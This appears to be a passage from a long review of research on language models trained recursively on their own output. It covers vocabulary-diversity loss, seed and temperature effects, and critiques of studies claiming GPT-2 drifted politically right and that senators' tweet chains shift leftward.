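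They conclude that variety declines fastest in stories, the task with the most creative freedom. The type-token ratio supports this only when human text is the baseline, in which case it fell by 73% for stories, 50% for summaries and 45% for abstracts. Most of the loss in stories came from fine-tuning once on human text, before any model had trained on another model's output. From generation 0 to generation 5, the ratio fell by 27% for stories and 39% for summaries, while distinct-3 fell most for abstracts, also by 39%. Stories lost the most only in syntactic diversity, which fell by 54%, compared with 50% for summaries.

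The tasks also used different decoding settings, which makes it hard to attribute the differences to creativity. The temperature was 0.3 for summaries, 0.5 for abstracts and 0.7 for stories. For summaries, nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.1 was used as well, so the model almost always picked its most probable token.

Code links in the abstracts are a clear example of a common feature becoming more frequent. Many human abstracts in this field end with a link to the paper's code. By generation 2, a sample abstract had several invented links in a row, and the sample from generation 4 had even more filler of this kind.

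Text length does not explain the decline. Guo, Shang and colleagues cut summaries to 20 words, abstracts to 50 and stories to 150 before computing type-token ratios. Average length after the cut barely changed for abstracts and stories. For summaries, it rose from 18.2 to 19.7 words because fewer ended before the limit. That 8% increase would lower the ratio by a few per cent at most, far less than the 39% drop they observed.

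### Temperature and random seeds

All three temperatures in that experiment were below 1, which should narrow the vocabulary on its own because it favors likely words. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) ran chains at temperature 1 with eight pretrained models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. Each model wrote continuations of 4,200 Wikipedia paragraph openings. They filtered out very short or repetitive texts and trained a fresh copy of the model on 2,100 of the rest. Generation 0 is the pretrained model's output before any of this training. For each generation, they measured the share of four-word sequences in 800 texts that were distinct.

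When every text had its own random seed, this share was at least 98% in all eight models at generation 3. It was still 99.9% at generation 5 in the two models followed that far.

Diversity collapsed when the seed was set differently. A seed is the number a program uses to generate its random draws. Liu and Han used vLLM, a program for running language models, which draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to random number. If all the texts in a batch share a seed, the same tokens get favourable numbers at the same position in every text. Training on these texts makes those tokens more probable. If the next generation uses the same seed, those tokens get the same favourable numbers and are picked even more often.

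When all texts shared a seed that repeated in every generation, the share of distinct sequences fell to between 4.5% and 38% by generation 3 in seven of the eight models. In several chains, a single phrase ended up in nearly every text. The seed had to be both shared and repeated to cause this drop. In StableLM-2-1.6B, the share fell to 15% with a repeated shared seed, but stayed at 95.5% when the shared seed changed each generation and at 99.8% when each text had its own repeated seed. In another test on this model, 30% of the texts used the repeated shared seed. By generation 3, the phrase "La County Public Access" appeared in 43% of the texts with that seed and in none of the others.

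Some published reports of rapid narrowing may therefore be due more to the sampling software than to recursive training. Liu and Han examined data that Kazdan and colleagues released from an experiment with Google's Gemma-2-27B. In one iteration, three quarters of the rows were texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times, close to the 64 copies that the experiment's seed setting would produce. Liu and Han did not check which other reports of fast collapse have this problem.

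Temperature affects variety even when the seeds are independent. At temperature 0.7, the share of distinct sequences in StableLM-2-1.6B fell in every generation, from 99.1% to 91.6% by generation 6, but at temperature 1 it did not fall. This difference is expected from sharpening, though Liu and Han tested the lower temperature on only two models and ran most conditions only once.

A steady score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the measure is already close to its maximum. At 99.9%, fewer than 100 of the nearly 80,000 four-word sequences in the sample are repeats. A model could lose thousands of rare words and still combine the remaining ones into new sequences. Liu and Han's decoder also penalised repeated tokens, and their filter removed texts with too many repeated word pairs.

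Nonsensical text can also score well. Granite-3.3-2B, an IBM model, scored 99.6% at generation 3, when 93% of its texts contained long runs of brackets and punctuation. Two Qwen models drifted into word lists and switched between languages while their scores stayed above 98%.

Passing on the weights as well as the text made little difference in the one comparison Liu and Han ran. StableLM-2-1.6B scored 99.8% at generation 5 of a continued chain, compared with 99.9% in the restarted version.

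### Variety within a text and across texts

Ming Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, reports a rise in measured variety. Liu trained GPT-2 and four other models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters, on their own text for ten rounds in continued chains without human text. In GPT-2's chain, the type-token ratio over 100-word stretches rose from 89.2% to 98.0%, and the average word length rose from 4.91 to 6.15 characters.

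The same text became poorer by other measures. Question marks fell by 92% and passive verbs by 56%, while connectives such as "however" and "moreover" more than doubled. GPT-2's perplexity on its own text fell by 68%, so the text became much more predictable to the model. The rates of features such as question marks and passive verbs barely changed in a control chain where GPT-2 trained on fresh human text in every round.

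A ratio of 98% is unusually high for English, because 100 words of ordinary prose repeat "the", "of" and "and" several times. The decoder's penalty on repeated tokens may be the cause. In Liu and Han's earlier experiment with shared pools, similar penalties cut the rate of function words by more than half. Ming Liu reports no type-token ratios for chains without the penalty, so this explanation is a guess.

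The rise is compatible with the decline that Guo, Shang and colleagues found, because a ratio over 100 words measures only repetition within a passage. Suppose a model wrote the same 100-word passage 3,000 times, containing 98 different words. The ratio over 100 words would be 98%, while the ratio over all the passages pooled together would be 0.03%. A chain can produce texts that each repeat few words but increasingly resemble one another.

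Comparisons of current models with human writers show a similar split, although they involve no recursive training. *SlopBench* (2026) measures vocabulary diversity with MTLD, which is roughly the number of words a text runs before its type-token ratio drops below a set level. The models scored higher than the matching human texts in all 72 combinations of model and type of writing. For emails, where lengths were most similar, the models scored 107.3 to 149.8, and the human writers scored 101.5. Mistral Large had a middling diversity score but opened its texts in highly repetitive ways.

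*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) compares vocabulary across whole collections of texts and finds the opposite result. As more text accumulates, new words appear much faster in human writing than in model writing. Because the models' responses were about three times as long as the human ones, an uncorrected type-token ratio would have exaggerated the gap.

### How much human text prevents the loss

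Human text can slow the narrowing, but a small amount may have little effect. In another version of the story chain, Guo, Shang and colleagues added about one fresh human story for every four model-written ones. Lexical and syntactic diversity fell almost as much as before.

Diversity fell faster when the researchers discarded the 20% of stories that a classifier rated least acceptable as English. They suggest that quality filters favour common, less inventive writing.

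Kovač and colleagues varied the share of synthetic data more systematically, but they tracked semantic diversity and quality, not vocabulary. Their 20-generation chains used four pretrained models (Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, SmolLM-1.7B and Falcon3-1B). Their five datasets were general tweets, US senators' tweets, two collections of Reddit posts and the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles.

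On the general tweets, semantic diversity and quality barely changed when the synthetic share was 1/16. The losses grew at 1/8 and 1/4 and levelled off at about 1/2. If vocabulary behaves similarly, this could explain why including one human story in five made little difference to Guo, Shang and colleagues' chain.

How much model-generated text a chain can include without losing vocabulary variety depends on the dataset. Compared with generation 0, variety fell more for general tweets and one of the Reddit collections than for senators' tweets and the other Reddit collection. Unlike in the other datasets, the losses for Wikipedia text were largest at intermediate shares of generated text.

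Kovač and colleagues suggest that models learn more readily from model-written text because it resembles what they already tend to write. When such text makes up an intermediate share of the training data, a model would mostly ignore the human text and learn from a fairly small amount of model-written text. At a high share, it would have more model-written text to learn from.

They tested this idea with a toy model in which the data are whole numbers and each generation is biased toward even ones. Intermediate shares did the most damage when the human data contained only odd numbers. The effect disappeared when the human data included even numbers or when the generations had no bias. This result makes the explanation plausible but does not show that the same thing happened with Wikipedia.

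To find out why some text is more vulnerable, Kovač and colleagues divided four of the datasets into 800 clusters of texts. They ran two chains on each cluster, with synthetic shares of 1/8 and 1/4. They used regression to estimate how the final losses varied with each of six properties of the human text, holding the others fixed: lexical diversity, semantic diversity, quality, sentiment, length and how closely the spread of meanings resembled a bell curve.

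Chains that started from text with a more varied vocabulary lost more semantic diversity and quality. Lexical diversity was statistically significant in 11 of the 18 regressions, more often than any other property, and was always associated with larger losses. Greater semantic diversity and higher quality in the human text were generally associated with smaller losses. Lexical diversity here describes the text at the start of the chain, so the result doesn't show whether a more varied vocabulary shrinks faster.

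The regressions also cannot establish that varied vocabulary causes the losses. In the pooled regression, higher-quality text lost less semantic diversity. But when Kovač and colleagues ran separate chains on texts of each quality level, they saw no clear effect on semantic diversity except for senators' tweets. They did not run a similar test for lexical diversity.

Different kinds of text seem to lose variety separately, even within one model. When each chain trained on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs together, only three of the 21 significant effects in the regressions linked the properties of one kind of text to losses in another.

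### Several models in one loop

Using more models does not reliably preserve variety. Kovač and colleagues tried between 1 and 20 models per generation, and the share of synthetic data affected semantic diversity and quality in much the same way.

Liu and Han trained three models on a pool of text that the models wrote in equal shares. With independent seeds, at least 99.9% of each model's four-word sequences were distinct at generation 3. With the repeated shared seed, two of the models fell to 24% and 14%, even though the other model, whose text they also trained on, stayed at 95.5%.

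Models that train on each other's text can also become more alike. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (*What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, 2026) fine-tuned one copy of a model on science questions and another on school mathematics problems. Both copies also trained on text from books. In later generations, some or all of the training data came from a shared pool of text written by the two copies. The chains ran for 15 generations with OPT-350M and Llama 3.2 1B, and for 8 with Llama 3.2 3B.

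When half of the training data was model-written, the mathematics copy of Llama 3.2 1B became better at predicting science answers, and its error on mathematics rose only slightly, from 1.2 to 1.3. That error rose to 1.9 when all the data was model-written. Vu and colleagues also analysed a simplified version that used linear regression instead of language models. The random error in each model's estimates grew without limit when updates reused none of the original human data, but levelled off when they reused any of it, provided that the synthetic data covered similar cases to the original data.

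They compared embeddings of the two copies' answers, where a similarity of 1 means identical direction. With half the data model-written, similarity rose from 0.73 to 0.88 on science questions and from 0.88 to 0.93 on mathematics. With only human data, it fell to 0.70 on science and 0.79 on mathematics. These figures measure the similarity between the two models, so each model's own vocabulary could have stayed just as varied. Shared human text also raised similarity on passages from the books, from 0.50 to 0.59, when neither copy trained on model-written text.

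## Did GPT-2 really move to the political right?

Wang, Wu and colleagues reported in *Bias Amplification* (2024) that the share of GPT-2's news articles labeled right-leaning by a classifier rose from 54% to 68% over six generations. The rise is probably too large to be sampling noise. But the researchers ran the experiment only once, and most of the increase may reflect the disappearance of left-leaning text. It is also unclear how well the classifier worked as the articles became less coherent.

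### One chain of ten generations

Wang and colleagues took 1,518 political articles published by US news outlets between 2012 and 2018. Equal numbers came from outlets that AllSides, which rates media bias, classes as left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on these articles to get generation 0. They probably used the smallest GPT-2, which has about 124 million parameters, since they later analyse 9,216 neurons and that version has 12 layers of 768.

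To make the next training set, the researchers had the model continue each 64-token block of a human article for another 64 tokens, as Shumailov and colleagues had done, and joined the continuations into a new article. The researchers used greedy decoding, which they call deterministic. They trained generation 1 on the resulting 1,518 synthetic articles and repeated the process until generation 10.

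The prompts came from the same human articles every time, so a third of them still came from left-leaning outlets at the end of the chain. This kept the topics close to the original ones. It also made every synthetic article a patchwork, because each piece continues a different block of the human text rather than the piece before it. One generation 0 article contains the words "But Trump's decision to immigration", apparently where two pieces meet.

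In the first version of the paper, Wang and colleagues write that they used the synthetic text to "further fine-tune the model", which describes training the same model further in each generation. They count 66 models in total, from 11 generations in each of six set-ups, so each set-up was run once.

They measured political lean with a classifier trained on other articles from the same collection. They built it from RoBERTa, a language model better suited to labelling text than to writing it. The classifier reached a macro F1 score of 0.92 on human-written articles it had not seen. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if most articles the classifier puts in a category belong there and it finds most of those that do. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three categories.

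### Where the extra right-leaning articles came from

Before any fine-tuning, the classifier labelled 46.8% of GPT-2's articles right-leaning, 47.9% centrist and about 5% left-leaning. At generation 0, after GPT-2 had trained on the balanced human articles, the right-leaning share was 53.7%. It kept rising to a peak of 67.6% at generation 6 and then levelled off.

Wang and colleagues describe the centrist share as stable at about 35% throughout, but it cannot have been quite that high at generation 6, when the right-leaning share peaked at 67.6%. At most 32.4% of articles could then have been centrist, and only if none were left-leaning.

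If the centrist share was 35% at generation 0, the left-leaning share was about 11%. If no left-leaning articles remained by generation 6, about 11 of the 13.9 points that the right gained would have come from the left and about 3 from the centre. If 2% of the articles were still left-leaning, about 9 points would have come from the left and 5 from the centre. Either way, the right gained mostly from the left, as long as the centrist share stayed near 35%.

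Much of the left-leaning text that GPT-2 lost in later generations had appeared only after it was trained on the human articles. That training roughly doubled the left-leaning share of its output, from 5% to 11%, while the centrist share fell from 48% to 35%. The right-leaning share also rose, which Wang and colleagues call surprising because the human articles were balanced, but the left-leaning share grew proportionally more. As a result, the right's share of partisan articles fell from about 90% to 83%. Later generations reversed this small move towards balance.

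### More than noise?

If each generation's 1,518 articles were independent draws, chance would typically move the right-leaning share by about 1.3 percentage points per generation and 3.1 points over six generations. The share actually rose 13.9 points, more than four times the six-generation figure.

This comparison is only a rough guide, because deterministic decoding involves no random draws. The randomness comes from training instead, and it can affect many articles at once. For example, a model that picks up a stock phrase about the president may use it in hundreds of articles.

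If articles changed category in groups of ten, the 1,518 articles would carry as much information as about 150 independent ones. Chance would then typically move the share by about 10 points over six generations, and a rise of 13.9 points would be unremarkable. The group size of ten is invented, however, and the true noise could also be smaller than the simple formula suggests. Only repeated training chains could show whether the rise was due to chance.

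The first version of the paper compares decoding methods, which is the closest thing to a repeat of the experiment. Wang and colleagues ran the chain with deterministic decoding, beam search and nucleus sampling, and report that the right-leaning share grew significantly after generation 2 in all three. This makes it less likely that the rise was an accident of one chain or of always taking the most probable token. The nucleus sampling result matters most because only that method draws tokens at random.

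However, the three chains were not independent. They used the same human articles, prompts and classifier, and may have started from the same generation 0 model. In Roe and colleagues' reruns, a trend recurred when the chains started from the same first model but disappeared when they retrained that model.

The quality of the articles fell with every decoding method. Wang and colleagues measured this with the Gibberish Detector, a classifier that sorts sentences into four levels, which they scored as 0 for noise, 1 for incoherent phrases, 2 for mild gibberish and 3 for clean sentences. They then averaged the scores over each article. The table shows the one sample article they print for each method. The human originals scored 2.81 for the deterministic sample and 2.70 for the other two.

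| Decoding | Quality at generation 0 | Generation 5 | Generation 10 | Perplexity at generation 0 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 2.58 | 2.01 | 1.24 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| Beam search | 2.26 | 1.07 | 0.93 | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| Nucleus sampling | 2.47 | 2.20 | 1.59 | 19.1 | 27.5 |

Average perplexity also fell steadily in the deterministic and beam search chains because repetitive text is easy to predict, although lower perplexity would normally suggest improvement.

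### Would sharpening look the same?

A process that favours the largest category would have produced a similar rise. The shares at generation 0 were roughly 11% left, 35% centre and 54% right. If sharpening squares these shares over six generations and rescales them to sum to 100%, they become about 3% left, 29% centre and 68% right. The 68% matches the observed peak.

Deterministic decoding is a plausible cause of such sharpening. If GPT-2 gives a right-leaning continuation a probability of 55% and a neutral one 45%, deterministic decoding picks the right-leaning one every time.

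Sharpening explains the later generations less well. At the same rate, it would have raised the right-leaning share to about 79% by generation 10 and cut the centrist share to 20%, but the right-leaning share levelled off. The fixed prompts may have limited sharpening, because passages from centrist articles can keep leading to centrist continuations however many times the model is retrained.

A pull back towards what GPT-2 wrote before fine-tuning fits the results even less well. The right-leaning share was 46.8% before fine-tuning and 53.7% at generation 0, so such a pull should have lowered it in later generations, but it rose. Some other kind of pull is still possible, because the theory does not predict a fixed resting point for a continued chain.

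### What happened when human articles stayed in the training data

Keeping human text in the training data reversed the rise in right-leaning output. Wang and colleagues ran one chain that kept a random 10% of the human articles in every round and another that accumulated all earlier training sets. In both, such output ended near 42%, about 12 percentage points lower than at generation 0 and lower than before any fine-tuning. By generation 10, the human articles made up one eleventh of the accumulated data, so both chains finished with a similar share of human text.

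Oddly, these chains ended less right-leaning than generation 0, which had trained only on human articles. One possible reason is that the model in a continued chain trains on human articles again in every round, so it may gradually learn their political balance better than it did the first time. A chain that kept training only on the human articles would test this, and the experiment needed one as a control. The six set-ups in the first version are the three decoding methods and three attempts to reduce bias, and none of them trains only on human text after generation 0.

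In their third attempt to reduce bias, Wang and colleagues deliberately overfit the model by training each generation for 25 passes over the data instead of 5 and removing weight decay, a setting that discourages large weights. The right-leaning share grew less in the early generations but still grew later, and overfitting made the text even less coherent.

Descriptions of these results conflict. In the first version of their paper, Wang and colleagues write that keeping or accumulating human text even reduced the bias. In the abstract of the version published in December 2025, they write that bias amplification persists even without model collapse. *Bias Amplification*, a summary from Holistic AI, where several of them work, goes further, claiming that none of the three methods stopped the bias from growing.

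The figures for the right-leaning share support the first version. The final share of 42% is still above the one third that a balanced model would produce, so some bias remained, but less than in generation 0.

A chain that started with only centrist articles supports the later claim better. The centrist share of its output rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. Wang and colleagues kept some of the human articles in the training data, but these were also centrist, so they could only push the output further towards the centre. In generation 0, 27% of the output was not centrist, so the model had not fully matched its training data. Further training on the same kind of text could have closed part of that gap without the model amplifying anything.

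The centrist chain is also consistent with sharpening, since in both chains the category that was largest at generation 0 grew. Squaring the shares would raise a category from 72.9% to between 88% and 94%, depending on how the rest is split between left and right. If GPT-2 had a strong preference for right-leaning text regardless of its training data, the centrist chain should have moved right.

### A confident score for broken text

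AllSides rates outlets, not individual articles, so the classifier learned to recognise what kind of outlet an article came from. Some clues to the kind of outlet are unrelated to political opinion. The researchers checked the articles by hand and removed details that identified the source or author, but an outlet's style is harder to remove. Fragments of web pages such as "Read more" also appear in GPT-2's output. A good score on human articles from the same collection does not show how much the classifier relied on such clues.

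Wang and colleagues follow one article through the chain. The original, from the left-leaning outlet NBC News, explains why Donald Trump would find it hard to soften his position on immigration. These are the probabilities that the classifier gave to each category:

| Text | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human original | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| Generation 0 | 0.001 | 0.996 | 0.003 |
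| Generation 4 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.995 |
| Generation 10 | 0.007 | 0.413 | 0.580 |

The researchers' own reading agrees with the classifier up to generation 4. They point out that generation 0 changed "undocumented immigrants" to "illegal immigrants" and left out the electoral motives the original discussed. By generation 4, the text praised the president as "a man of action" who had won by a wide margin.

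A human reader might well call that right-leaning. But the generation 4 text uses "a man of action" nine times. In it, Trump's campaign manager calls the president's comments "a complete fabrication", and Barack Obama signs an order suspending entry from seven mostly Muslim countries. The classifier's confidence in its answer was still 99.5%.

The generation 10 text is mostly the words "the president" repeated. It also includes a promise to stand up for the rule of law and a claim that one of the president's statements is a lie. The classifier gave it a 0.58 probability of being right-leaning. Wang and colleagues count texts by category, so this one adds as much to the right-leaning share as the generation 4 text, which scored 0.995. Averaging the probabilities would at least have preserved the difference in confidence.

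If the classifier tends to label broken text "right", GPT-2 would seem to move right as its writing decayed. The chains with human text fit this explanation, because their articles stayed more coherent and were less often right-leaning. Two other results count against it. The right-leaning share levelled off after generation 6 although the samples kept getting worse, and the overfitted models wrote worse text overall but were less right-leaning in the early generations.

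A simple test would be to scramble human articles from all three groups and see which labels the classifier gives them. The researchers could also report the right-leaning share among coherent articles only. This would not require any new training, because they measured both coherence and political lean for the generated articles.

### Does bias grow separately from model collapse?

Wang and colleagues conclude that bias grows through a different mechanism from model collapse. They support this with a mathematical condition, a simulation and an analysis of GPT-2's neurons. If they are right, developers could prevent collapse and still end up with an increasingly biased model.

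The condition treats the model's weights θ as the sum of a biased part and an unbiased part. A training step changes the weights by −η∇*L*, where ∇*L* is the gradient, the direction in which the prediction error rises fastest, and η is the size of the step. The researchers define

*c* = (θ_biased / ‖θ_biased‖) · ∇*L*

which measures how far the gradient points in the direction of the biased part. A step changes the length of that part by −η*c*, so bias grows when *c* is negative.

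This is true almost by definition, since it means that bias grows when training pushes the weights towards more bias. It does not predict when that will happen. Instead of calculating *c* for GPT-2, the researchers looked for neurons that change along with the bias.

The simulation replaces the language model with a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1. The "pretrained" curve is proportional to *x*²(1 − *x*) and has a mean of 0.6. The real data come from a balanced curve, proportional to *x*(1 − *x*), with a mean of 0.5. In each round, the researchers draw 100,000 numbers, so sampling error is tiny. They then fit a new curve by weighted maximum likelihood, which means they choose the curve that makes the data most probable but count some data points more than others. In the first round, the weights come from the pretrained curve. After that, both the data and the weights come from the curve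 fitted in the previous round.

Over ten generations, the curve moved towards 0.6 and became more peaked. Without the weights, it stayed where it was. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that bias can grow without sampling error, which they regard as the main cause of model collapse.

The curve moved because weighting the data has the same effect as multiplying the data's curve by the weighting curve. The first round therefore fits *x*(1 − *x*) × *x*²(1 − *x*) = *x*³(1 − *x*)², which has its peak at 0.6 and a mean of 0.571. In every later round, the data and the weights come from the same curve, so the new curve is the old one squared and rescaled, which is sharpening with an exponent of 2.

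After the first round, the peak never moves. The mean rises to 0.583, then 0.591, and approaches 0.6 only because the rest of the curve disappears. By generation 10, the standard deviation should have fallen from about 0.17 to 0.007. The simulation shows that bias can grow without sampling error, but after the first round it grows because variety is lost. That loss is itself part of model collapse, so the simulation does not show that bias growth and model collapse are separate.

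The neuron analysis is closer to a test of the claim, because it uses the GPT-2 models themselves. In the first version, Wang and colleagues checked whether changes in each neuron's weight from one generation to the next went along with changes in the right-leaning share or in text quality. They found 553 neurons linked to political lean and one linked to quality. When they looked instead at how strongly neurons responded to the prompts, they found 3,062 linked to political lean and two linked to quality.

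In the revised version, Wang and colleagues report 389 neurons linked to both lean and quality, so the number linked to quality rose from one to at least 389. The threshold for a link also seems to have changed. In the first version, the *p*-value (the probability of so strong a link arising by chance) had to be below about 0.0000014, to allow for the large number of tests. The revised appendix gives a threshold of 0.05, which about 460 of the 9,216 neurons would pass by chance even if none were connected to political lean.

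The two sets of neurons the researchers found share 389 neurons, close to the 363 or so that two unrelated sets of the same sizes would share. The researchers interpret this limited overlap as a sign of different mechanisms, and it does give little reason to suspect a common one. But lists that contain many chance findings would also overlap by about this much. Even the stricter analysis linked the responses of a third of all neurons to political lean, which looks more like a general change in the model than a specific mechanism for bias. Correlations also cannot show that these neurons cause the lean. To test that, the researchers would have to alter the neurons and see whether political lean changed while quality did not.

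*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) also provides evidence that bias can grow before general ability falls. It measures gender bias by how much better a model predicts people's occupations for one gender than for the other. This gap stayed at roughly 11 to 13 with human training text, but reached 14 to 20 with model-written text, depending on the version of the experiment. It generally grew before scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell significantly. The two changes may still have the same cause, since MMLU does not measure variety and the models' output may already have begun to narrow.

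### Would other models move right?

GPT-2's initial lean may not be typical. Yoo and Shin (2025), in *Fair or Framed?*, analysed 10,850 news articles written by seven language models and found a persistent lean to the left. GPT-2 is a base model, meaning it has only had pretraining. Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024), in *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, compared news generated by base models with news generated by instruction-tuned models, which are also trained to follow instructions. They found significant differences between the two, and the instruction-tuned models showed a consistent political bias.

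Neither study trained models on their own output. But if repeated training of that kind mainly enlarges the category that is already largest, it could move a left-leaning model further left. The human text may also matter, because in Kovač and colleagues' chains on tweets, the direction of the shift depended on how that text leaned.

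## Does the starting text decide which way political lean moves?

Kovač and colleagues tested this by running chains on five mixtures of left-wing and right-wing tweets by US senators. The models' tweets became milder when the starting mixture was strongly left-wing or strongly right-wing. They moved further left when it was moderately left-wing, and crossed to the left of neutral when it was moderately right-wing. The starting text clearly affected the direction of the shift, but a single pull towards a point slightly left of neutral could produce all of these results.

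### Five mixtures of senators' tweets

The tweets date from 2021, the first year of Joe Biden's presidency. After removing links and very short posts, the researchers had 94,878 tweets. Their judge model scored each one from 0 (radical left) to 100 (radical right), with 50 as neutral. They split the tweets into left-wing and right-wing groups, then built five datasets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the tweets came from the left-wing group.

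Each dataset supplied the human text for Kovač and colleagues' usual restarted chains, with 20 generations and five random seeds.

The moderate datasets mix left-wing and right-wing tweets, so they are moderate only on average. For example, if the left-wing tweets averaged 25 and the right-wing ones 75, the five datasets would average 75, 62.5, 50, 37.5 and 25. The middle dataset could average 50 even if almost none of its tweets were neutral.

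Kovač and colleagues do not state the synthetic share for this experiment, but the size of the dataset suggests a lower limit. A chain needs 8,000 human tweets for generation 0 and new ones for each later generation. Over 20 generations, that comes to 46,000 tweets with a synthetic share of one half and 65,000 with one quarter. If the left and right parts each held about half of the tweets and the researchers never reused one, the all-left and all-right chains must have had a synthetic share of roughly one half or more. In a separate experiment that split the senators' tweets by quality, the researchers tested only shares of three quarters and above because they lacked data.

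They present the political results as graphs, and their text gives neither the average scores nor the spread between runs. The spread matters most for the moderate datasets, where a difference of a few points determines whether a chain has crossed neutral. If individual tweets have a standard deviation of 25 points, the sampling error is about 1.6 points for the average of the 250 tweets scored in each generation, and about 0.7 for the average over five runs. A shift of a few points would exceed this sampling error, but it might not exceed the other differences between runs.

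The evidence for the moderate starts is also thin because there were only five datasets. Two were the all-left and all-right extremes, so at most three can show a chain moving further left or crossing over.

### One resting point, several outcomes

Suppose the average score moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards 45 in each generation, so *c* = 45 and λ = 0.1 in the formula for a pull towards a resting point. After 20 generations, about 12% of the original distance from 45 remains.

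| Human text | Result in Kovač and colleagues | Example start | After 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly left | Milder | 10 | 40.7 |
| Moderately left | Further left | 48 | 45.4 |
| Moderately right | Crossed to the left | 52 | 45.9 |
| Strongly right | Milder | 80 | 49.3 |

In every row, the chain moves towards a resting point of 45. The outcomes look different only because the researchers measure bias from 50, which is neutral. A chain that starts between 45 and 50 moves away from neutral, so its bias appears to grow. A chain that starts at 52 passes through neutral on its way to 45.

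If there is a pull, chains that start at extreme values should also move furthest, as Kovač and colleagues found. In the example, the chains that start at 10 and 80 each move about 31 points, while the one that starts at 48 moves less than 3.

The example does not fit the strongly right-wing chains perfectly. In it, any right-wing chain that starts below 86 ends up on the left, and one that starts at 80 ends slightly past neutral. But Kovač and colleagues describe the strongly right-wing chains as less biased, not reversed.

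Adding human tweets to the calculation removes this problem. Suppose a quarter of each generation's training text is human and the rest comes from earlier models, with the same *c* and λ. If the human tweets have an average score of *h*, the models' output settles at about 0.69*h* + 0.31 × 45. Human tweets averaging 10 lead to output at 20.8, and those averaging 80 lead to output at 69.2. The moderate datasets still behave as before, since 48 leads to 47.1 and 52 leads to 49.8, just left of neutral. The real chains would approach these values slowly, because each model trains on a sample of text from all earlier generations.

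Kovač and colleagues added fresh tweets from the same dataset in each round, so the human mixture influenced the chain throughout. Their experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the first training text from that of the later additions. To isolate the starting text, they could begin chains with different mixtures and then add no more human text. If those chains all ended at the same score, the starting text would affect which way the score moved but not its final value.

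### How much happened in the first round?

Kovač and colleagues describe bias as reduced, amplified or reversed by comparing the last generation with the human tweets, so part of the difference could come from the first round of fine-tuning. Repetition did contribute, because the scores in their graph shift progressively towards neutral over time. How much it contributed is unclear, especially for the moderate datasets, where the whole effect may be only a few points.

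Using the judge's scores to sort tweets into the left-wing and right-wing parts of the dataset could also exaggerate the first step. If the judge misread some neutral tweets as partisan, the human averages would look more extreme than the tweets really were. A model that imitated the tweets well might then write text that scored closer to 50, even though it was no milder than the tweets. This would create a gap at generation 0, but it would not explain movement that continued for many generations.

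A control chain trained only on human tweets would help to separate both effects from that of training on model-written tweets.

### Fewer extreme tweets, more neutral ones

Kovač and colleagues also sorted the generated tweets into eight groups by political score. The shares of extreme left-wing and right-wing tweets tended to fall, the shares of milder ones stayed about level, and the neutral share rose. The share of tweets that scored exactly 50 rose steadily. Non-political tweets became only slightly more common, so the models had not simply moved away from political topics.

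The researchers suggest that neutral tweets gradually replaced extreme ones. The share of milder tweets stayed level, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it, because tweets across the scale could each have become slightly milder. For example, if 5% of the output moved from extreme left to mildly left and another 5% moved from mildly left to neutral, the mildly left-wing share would also stay the same.

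Losing extreme tweets would not produce this pattern on its own. In a set of tweets that is 15% extreme left, 20% mildly left, 30% neutral, 20% mildly right and 15% extreme right, removing half of the extreme tweets and leaving the rest unchanged would raise the neutral share to 35%, but it would also raise each mild share to about 24%. In the senators' chains, the mild shares appeared to stay level, so some other process must have increased neutral tweets relative to mildly partisan ones.

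Sharpening could have increased the share of neutral tweets if they were already the largest group. With an exponent of 1.2, five rounds of sharpening would turn the shares in the example into about 9%, 17%, 48%, 17% and 9%. The neutral share would grow a lot, while the mild groups' shares would change little. But this explanation requires neutral tweets to have been the largest group in every dataset where their share grew, including datasets drawn entirely from one political side.

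Sharpening might explain why some moderately right-wing chains crossed to the left. Suppose 45% of the tweets score 40, 30% score 50 and 25% score 75. The average is about 52, slightly to the right, but the largest group is on the left. Sharpening would enlarge that group and move the average left. Each group's share in the human tweets and at generation 0 would show whether this could have happened.

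The strongly right-wing text became milder, which sharpening between the left-wing and right-wing tweets does not explain by itself. Sharpening alone would keep an entirely right-wing dataset on the right and push a mostly right-wing mixture further right.

### A leftward pull beyond the move to neutral

When Kovač and colleagues removed neutral tweets from the analysis, the chains that shifted least were those that started even further left than in the full analysis. (They wrote "political" tweets in their graph's caption, but the text makes clear that they meant politically neutral ones.) They infer that chains may have two tendencies, one towards neutral text and one towards left-wing text.

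Part of this change is arithmetic, because excluding neutral tweets would make any existing lean look stronger. If half of the tweets are neutral and score 50, and the others average 40, the whole set averages 45. Removing the neutral tweets lowers the average to 40 without changing any tweet.

Still, the growth of neutral tweets cannot explain a leftward shift among the partisan ones. Either left-wing tweets became more common relative to right-wing tweets, or the content of the partisan tweets changed, for example because right-wing tweets became milder. Reporting the number of tweets on each side and their average score would distinguish these possibilities.

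The main experiment mixed four pretrained models. Kovač and colleagues also ran chains with only one of them throughout, still restarting from the original weights in each generation. The results differed little, which helps to rule out an effect of mixing. Falcon3-1B seemed to have a slightly stronger leftward pull than the others, and Llama-3.2-1B a weaker one.

We would expect this agreement if the models had learned similar tendencies in pretraining. A restarted chain brings those tendencies back in every generation, as the theory of iterated learning predicts. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) provides some support for the link to pretraining. It compares the stances that Pythia-12B, Falcon-11B and versions of OLMo3-7B express on eight policy issues with the stances in training data. The two correlated strongly (0.88), but a correlation across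 eight issues cannot establish that the training data caused the models' stances.

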